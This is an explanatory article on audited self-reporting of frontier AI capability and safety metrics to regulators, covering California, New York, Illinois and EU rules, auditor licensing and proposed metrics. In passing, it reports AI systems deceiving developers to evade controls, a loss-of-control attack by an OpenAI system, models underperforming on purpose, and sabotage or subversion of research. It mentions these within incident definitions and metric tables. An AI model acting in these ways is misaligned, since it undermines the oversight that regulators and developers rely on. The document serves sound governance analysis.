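# Audited self-reporting of AI capability and safety metrics to regulators

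## What audited self-reporting is and why regulators depend on it

In audited self-reporting, a company measures something about its own activities and submits the figure to a regulator, and an independent party examines the figure and attests to it. Listed companies report their finances this way. In AI regulation, the reporting companies are frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their self-reported metrics include training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), scores on capability tests, how fast capabilities improve, spending on safety, and counts of incidents.

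A metric stands in for an underlying quantity. A regulator worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a model can do to a computer network, but it receives a score. How far the regulator can rely on that score depends on how the developer defined it, how well they measured it, what they left out and whether they told the truth.

Regulators in older industries also depend on self-reporting. US oil and gas operators report their own emissions, spill sizes and well pressure test results, and officials review the data and carry out field inspections. *Regulators Rely On Fossil Fuel Industry Data. How Often Is It Wrong?*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says that errors and fraud have undermined this system. Oil, gas and mining companies also report their reserves, which are the quantities they estimate they can profitably extract. They do so under standard definitions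 and with expert certification, which makes reserves reporting a natural model for reporting uncertain figures about AI.

### Why the developer holds the data

Much of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier model cannot be observed from outside the company that built it, whereas an oil inspector can at least visit the well.

Unreleased models are the clearest example of why regulators depend on self-reporting. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three recent unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested those models without its permission.

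The logs of how much computation a training run used are also internal records. Safety spending appears only in the company's accounts, where someone has to decide which salaries and computing time count as safety work. Other evidence exists only because the company looked for it. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of model use, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

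In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside the frontier labs. The gap between what the labs know and what outsiders know will probably widen. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep dangerous systems for internal use and partly because they already withhold details that criminals could exploit.

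### From measurement to decision

Three parties handle a reported figure. The developer measures and submits it. The certifier, a qualified person or organisation independent of the developer, examines the supporting records and signs off on the figure. The regulator then acts on the signed figure.

Training compute is one metric that could be reported this way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under an audited version of such a rule, engineers would extract the usage records of a training run and convert them into a count of operations. The company would decide which runs to include in the total, and an executive would approve the result. A certifier would then compare the total with the logs, check that the company had followed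 the prescribed method, and sign the report, sign it with reservations, or refuse to sign. The regulator would get the full report, and the public might get a version with non-public information redacted. Finally, the regulator would compare the total with its threshold to decide whether the developer had to submit anything more, such as test results or a description of its security.

On this path the regulator relies on the certifier instead of repeating the measurement, so it needs some authority over the certifier. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the examining, while public authorities set minimum requirements for independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditing firms, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Certification is also the least developed part of the process. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside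 evaluators could only query a model from the outside, and that evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

### Four ways a figure can mislead

Without a precise definition, the question "How much does AI speed up the company's research?" has no single answer. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over roughly the same period, The Indian Express reported, benchmark scores for the company's models grew at 1.9 times their earlier rate. A developer could report either number as "acceleration". The benchmark figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published 1.7, and METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. A standard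 definition solves this by specifying what to count, for which models and over what period, so that two honest companies in the same position would report the same number.

Even an exactly defined metric can be measured with error. METR (2026) concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The remedy is to report the uncertainty along with the figure. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a regulator whose rule takes effect at 2 would want to know that the interval includes values on both sides of that threshold. But an interval covers only the errors that its makers modelled. METR also warned that the benchmark index measures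 tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement, a problem that widening the interval would not fix.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is accurate. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close to 2 the company believed it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed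 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Revealing the private estimate would have taken an audit that covered what the developer left out, including the other estimates, the unfavourable tests and the models missing from the chart. A better definition or an error bar would not have revealed it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, and to adjust the scope as issues emerge, instead of only validating an approach the company chose in advance.

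The remaining case is falsification, in which the developer knowingly submits a wrong number or doctors the records behind it. Regulators have to rely heavily on penalties here, because ordinary audits are a weak defence against a determined liar. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and auditors believe they have promised much less. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued that legal sanctions for misreporting, whether negligent or deliberate, would push developers to build internal processes for reporting in good faith.

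These remedies do not substitute for one another. A heavy fine does not deter a developer from complying with a vague rule in whatever way makes it look best. The 2023 executive order left room for this because, as Kolt and colleagues pointed out, it demanded "information, reports, or records" about training without specifying what those had to contain.

### Testing, verification and audit

People use the word "audit" loosely for activities with different purposes. Testing, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a form of evaluation, measures a property of a model. For example, an evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. Verification determines whether a claim, such as a developer's figure for training compute, is true. An audit independently examines a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information.

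An auditor can be right about the part of a company it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, an evaluator can test a model expertly without learning whether the developer's reported score came from the same version, and a certifier can verify a compute figure exactly while a larger model goes unreported. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important unit of analysis, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

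Existing work covers parts of this range. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible", and METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument before publishing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review was largely a check on a claim, though Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their proposed assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This assessment came closer to examining organisations but covered only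 one kind of risk.

### What the alternatives cost

A government could do the measuring itself. This works for testing, since developers have fixed safety problems that the British and American institutes found. But governments can lack expertise and move slowly. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping the necessary specialists, and that a state monopoly on auditing would concentrate power over AI in one institution. Writing after the 2023 executive order, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no US agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI. Testing a finished model also doesn't measure training compute, safety spending or internal incidents. To measure those, officials would need the same access to company records as a certifier.

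Public disclosure without an audit is cheaper and lets anyone scrutinise the figures, but confidentiality limits what developers disclose. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the decision and accepted that it made METR's work harder for others to check. A duty to publish alone will not extract evidence that even an invited reviewer cannot publish. Kolt and colleagues also warned that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

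The remaining option is inference from outside data, which needs no cooperation from the developer. Analysts can plot the benchmark scores of released models over time, or guess at training compute from a company's supply of chips. But released models are a partial sample. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models rules this out. Outside inference is therefore better for raising suspicions about a reported figure than for replacing it.

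Estimates of the cost of audited self-reporting differ. In public comments collected by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, one business group put an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another group called the expense modest compared with the cost of development. For companies that train frontier models, money looks like a smaller problem than whether the auditors can be trusted. Guha and colleagues describe the independence of outside auditors and the accuracy of their work as notoriously difficult to rely on.

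### Two early proposals

By early 2024, the demand for outside checks had reached the US Senate. "We cannot rely on self-reporting alone," Senator John Hickenlooper argued in a speech that Axios covered in *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024).

Kolt and colleagues gave the most detailed early scheme that year. They divided what developers should report into three groups: development and deployment, risks and harms, and measures taken against those risks and harms. Information in the first group, which included current and upcoming training runs, would go only to governments. Information in the other two would also go to independent experts and to other developers who contributed reports themselves. The scheme could be voluntary, with developers paying a bond that would be returned if they took part in good faith, or required by regulation, with sanctions for misreporting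 and safe harbours to protect reporters from liability. Kolt and colleagues mentioned auditors only briefly, late in the paper, as approved outsiders who could help detect misreporting. They largely left open how to define the reported quantities or state their uncertainty.

The other proposal was modelled on accounting. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, called for mandatory AI disclosures in 2023, and *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) recounts the history behind the idea. After the stock-market crash of 1929, the American Institute of Accountants set out to standardise financial reporting, starting from practices that businesses already used. The Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to report in a standard format, but left the details to the accountants. Since 1973 a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written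 the rules with the regulator's approval. Auditors with privileged access check the accounts, and investors scrutinise what the companies publish. O'Reilly wanted AI companies to arrive at "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" in the same way, starting with the measurements they already used to run their businesses. Some of these mechanisms have attracted official interest. The ideas that NTIA drew from public comments included oversight boards for AI auditors and yearly, auditor-attested reviews of a company's controls over AI risk.

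The analogy is weakest at its starting point, because accountants in the 1930s had centuries of bookkeeping to codify, while frontier developers have a few years of fast-changing tests. O'Reilly's own project conceded in August 2025 that it "didn't get very far initially" because it was so hard to find a standard language for such a young technology. The project turned towards the monitoring data that companies already log internally, and towards building disclosure into the technical protocols that connect AI systems. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, later proposed using securities law directly, with companies reporting AI's material effects on their business instead of abstract capability measures. They noted that these duties would not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic while both remained private. A stock-market listing would remove that obstacle,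 and ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic was preparing for one in early November 2026. Even then, regulators would not learn what an unreleased model can do from reports on business effects.

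## What the law requires developers to report and who may audit it

Laws specific to frontier AI cover more of a company's internal work than securities law does, because several of them apply to models the company has not released. But most of what developers must file under these laws is prose, and few of the documents have to contain a measurement.

As of early December 2026, frontier developers have reporting duties in California and the European Union, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) notes that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Only Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028.

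### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern that the other two states followed. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started to train one. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies have to do the following:

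- They publish a safety framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, secure unreleased models and manage the risks of internal use. They review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- When they release a new frontier model, they publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
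- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their own choosing, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- They report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

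Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need only contain basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading human control. The California Legislature did not prescribe how to estimate such a risk or how likely it must be to count. Developers decide both in their own frameworks, so two companies with equally dangerous models could file quite different assessments and both comply.

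The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt, the damage fell short of a catastrophe and the model had not deceived the developer in this way. The law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage.

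SB 53 does not require an outside check on any of this. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties, and the transparency report must state the extent of their involvement, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that there was none. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

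*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. The paper adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. So far, self-regulation and disclosure are much better developed than government verification. thezvi cites Anthropic as an example of how a developer can treat the duties as a formality. It wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 alongside the separate safety policy it had adopted voluntarily, which in his view amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real".

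### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires much the same documents from much the same companies as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as part of a common state template, with shared definitions, thresholds and structure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and assigns oversight to an office within its Department of Financial Services. New York doesn't require an audit either. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law".

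Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third of these laws in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) found its scope and substance very similar to the other two, apart from the audit. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly statement of who they are, who owns them and whom the state can contact. Their risk assessment summaries must be machine-readable, to make the claims easier to verify.

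The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

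The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The report must also include a description of any material deviations, an assessment of the developer's internal controls, an explanation of the method and the lead auditor's signature. The developer must comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check that too. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit will cover incident reporting only to the extent that the developer commits to it in its framework.

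The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and sends the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If these officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. The auditor will therefore see more than the officials who rely on the audit. If a developer redacts the evidence for the auditor's conclusion as a trade secret, officials will have little more than the auditor's signature to support that conclusion.

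Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the annual audit a significant step beyond the other states' laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from disclosure to verification. The shift is real, but the auditor verifies only whether the company did what the section requires and what its own framework promises. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is any good. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk comes from the US standards institute NIST, and that framework is voluntary.

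The coalition's three states are Illinois, California and Virginia. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold than the American state laws and, unlike them, requires developers to record how much compute they used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and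 report serious incidents without undue delay.

The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Their first report of a serious incident is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also estimate when they will build a model that reaches a higher tier of risk, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. Hardly any other current rule requires developers to state how uncertain they are.

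The Code comes closer to requiring an outside check than SB 53 does. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators examine the model but do not attest to the developer's other figures. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to evaluate it.

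### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who carry out AI audits, but neither law requires developers to be audited.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who only runs a capability test or recalculates a developer's training compute may therefore not need to register.

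Applicants submit their qualifications and a standard operating procedure that cites the standards they apply and the basis for any accuracy claims. Registered auditors must turn down a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count. They may not audit systems they helped build. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way.

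An audit report under AB 1405 must contain the scope, the results and the documents that support them, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and a finding on whether the client followed its own safety standards. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. A reader who learns that the auditor never saw the training logs can give the conclusion less weight. The auditor must sign and date the report and keep the supporting records for at least ten years. However, the client is the only party to whom the auditor must give the report. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, but it doesn't routinely receive their findings.

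SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. The state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for those assessments. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, so two IVOs could measure the same thing differently. An IVO can lose its status for misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding.

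The law gives developers a mild incentive to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear but thinks courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

### The executive order and the experts' report

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs. The registry must open in 2027, but Mondaq's summary gives the deadline as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another.

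The order also convened a group of experts to consider stronger measures. According to Random Lengths News, these included stationing an IVO inside each frontier company, having IVOs verify the documents companies file under state law, and building a "kill switch" for frontier models. The group was also to consider extending the definition of a critical safety incident to loss-of-control events such as the 2026 attack by an OpenAI system on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not itself require companies to build a kill switch.

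The four experts were Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who both served in the White House, and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent bodies would test and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings, which regulators in Illinois lack.

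CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations. The state should consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would give regulators a figure relevant to the pace of AI research that does not depend on staff surveys or the choice of benchmark.

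None of this is binding yet. The legislature would have to pass it, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

### Proposals in Congress

The original FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to publish reports on their models, disclose safety incidents and undergo independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An auditor in Illinois has to decide only whether the company followed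 the rules and its own framework. The federal question matters more, but auditors would find it much harder to answer consistently unless someone defined an acceptable level of risk.

OpenAI supports the audit mandate but has not endorsed the whole bill. This is the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably would not take strong enough measures without government intervention.

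Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two rival bills. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they leave to the developer. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would need to see evidence first. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, making officials less dependent on what the companies submit, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As of 4 December, none of the bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still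 a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for independently audited risk reports and for giving evaluators access similar to that of employees. He wrote that a federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas.

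thezvi supports audited risk reports but cannot see how a law could specify them so that a company determined to game them would find it difficult. In his view such reports are informative when the people writing them respect the spirit of the exercise, and otherwise an auditor can at best notice that they don't. There is a technical side to this objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A mandate to audit does not solve that problem, and an auditor with full access can still end up certifying a poor measurement.

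### Which duties produce a number

A regulator can act on a reported number if the rules define the quantity and specify what happens when it reaches a certain value. Few current reporting rules do both.

| Duty | What the developer hands over | Does it yield a usable number? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in the three state laws | No figure; the developer applies the test itself | No |
| EU notification and technical documentation | Notice of passing 10²⁵ operations; compute and energy use on request | Yes |
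| Safety framework | Capability thresholds of the developer's choice | Only if the developer chose a numerical one |
| Transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Not necessarily; scores are optional |
| Internal-use summaries | Summaries of any assessments made | No |
| Incident reports | A date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description | A count of incidents, under a narrow definition |
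| Illinois audit, from 2028 | A signed opinion on compliance, with redactions | No, but officials can act on a failure |
| California experts' proposal | Computing power used to automate AI development | Yes, if it becomes law |

Training compute (first row) determines which developers fall under SB 53, yet the law does not require them to state it in their transparency reports. The state depends on each developer to count its own training operations and recognise that the law applies. The EU requires developers to include training compute in their technical documentation, and those that pass its threshold have further duties.

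Frameworks may contain numbers, but the developer picks them and can change them. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once AI has doubled the speed of the developer's research. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could sue if the developer reached that threshold without adding the safeguards. But the developer could raise the threshold first, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Regulators cannot use these figures to compare developers, because another developer might have no such threshold.

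Incident counts will be the first statistics California produces from the reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the reported incidents every year. A low count could mean that the models behaved well, that developers failed to notice incidents, or that what happened fell outside the definition of an incident. The state could tell these explanations apart only by examining developers' internal records, and SB 53 contains no routine procedure for that.

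By the same date, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide who must report, aiming for tests that people outside the company can verify. The current revenue test comes fairly close for listed companies, which publish audited accounts, but the compute test does not, because the logs behind the total belong to the developer.

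## Choosing which quantities to report

Legislators who want developers to file more numbers have to decide which ones. A quantity is worth reporting to a regulator if it meets four conditions:

- It bears on the risk. When the number changes, the danger should have changed too, or at least the date when it could arrive.
- It has a workable definition. Experts who apply the definition to the same records should get roughly the same figure.
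- It leaves records, such as logs or invoices, that an auditor can inspect later.
- It is costly to game. Companies should find it cheaper to change what they do than to change how the figure looks.

Six candidates meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Metric | Bearing on risk | Definition | Records | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Indirect | Good, given fixed counting rules | Usage logs and bills | Leave runs out of the total |
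| Capability index | Fairly direct | Good for a fixed set of tests | Test transcripts | Train on the tests, or underperform on purpose |
| Share of AI research led by AI | Direct for the pace of progress | Poor so far | Agent logs and code history | Reclassify tasks |
| Safety share of compute | Indirect; reflects effort, not results | Poor | Usage logs, which rarely settle a job's purpose | Relabel capability work |
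| Coverage of agent monitoring | Partial; ignores whether the monitor works | Good, given a list of systems in scope | Monitoring logs | Leave out awkward systems |
| Incident count | Direct | Disputed | Files on incidents the company noticed | Look less hard |

### Training compute and capability scores

Training compute has the best records. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper from the policy research organisation GovAI and the University of Oxford, Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect frontier companies to track compute meticulously because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. To hide a large training run, a developer would have to falsify its usage logs and probably its bills.

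Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. If a given benchmark score takes half as many operations as it did a year ago, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations now exempts models as capable as those that needed almost 2 × 10²⁶ last year. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking this efficiency gain as a separate metric, which would help a regulator decide when to lower the threshold.

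A capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, is closer than compute to what a regulator cares about, but developers have more influence over it. Test questions leak into training data, results depend on the software around the model, and companies can leave out weak results. A regulator that restricts companies whose scores are high also gives them a reason to score low. It therefore makes sense to collect both figures, since a model that used an enormous amount of compute and scored surprisingly badly would deserve a closer look.

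### How much of the research AI does

Neither figure shows how soon the next model will arrive, which depends partly on how much AI contributes to building it. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects on progress and oversight. They assigned 11 to companies, governments or third parties such as research nonprofits, focusing on metrics that had received too little attention.

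| Metric | What it covers | Who would collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Coding, replicating papers, choosing ideas | Companies |
| Human and AI comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies |
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's systems catch | Not assigned |
| Misalignment tests | Deception, sabotage and cheating in test settings | Not assigned; companies and outsiders already run them |
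| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Not assigned |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported productivity gains | Companies, with surveys designed by third parties |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's role in decisions such as launching a training run | Companies, with surveys designed by third parties; governments in confidence |
| Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Companies, with software from third parties |
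| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; third parties from public sources |
| Compute distribution | Compute used for each activity | Companies; governments in confidence; third parties from public sources |
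| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and with whose approval | Companies |

The capital share is the easiest of these to audit because companies already keep the necessary accounts for budgets and tax. It is a company's spending on compute for research and development divided by its total research and development spending, including salaries. If AI takes over work from people, the share should rise, but it also rises for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else, a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute budget for one big training run, the share rises to 86%, although people and AI still divide the work as before.

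How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure of research automation. Software would sort what is on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. If researchers spent much less time on their own experiments and much more on directing and reviewing AI, that would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may object to being monitored.

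Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest hiring outside organisations to gather the data under standard protocols. Most of the metrics also lag behind events, and progress may not follow them smoothly. For example, if people still had to set the direction of research, they could slow progress even after AI had taken over the other tasks. Automating that last task might barely change the metrics but greatly speed up progress.

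Anthropic has since published a figure of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026, covers research automation, agent oversight and compute allocation. To measure automation, the company grades its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, AI "leads" at AL4, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with human oversight. In August, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but none of the work had reached AL5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the 26% was up from 1% in March and that the nonprofit Epoch AI developed the scale.

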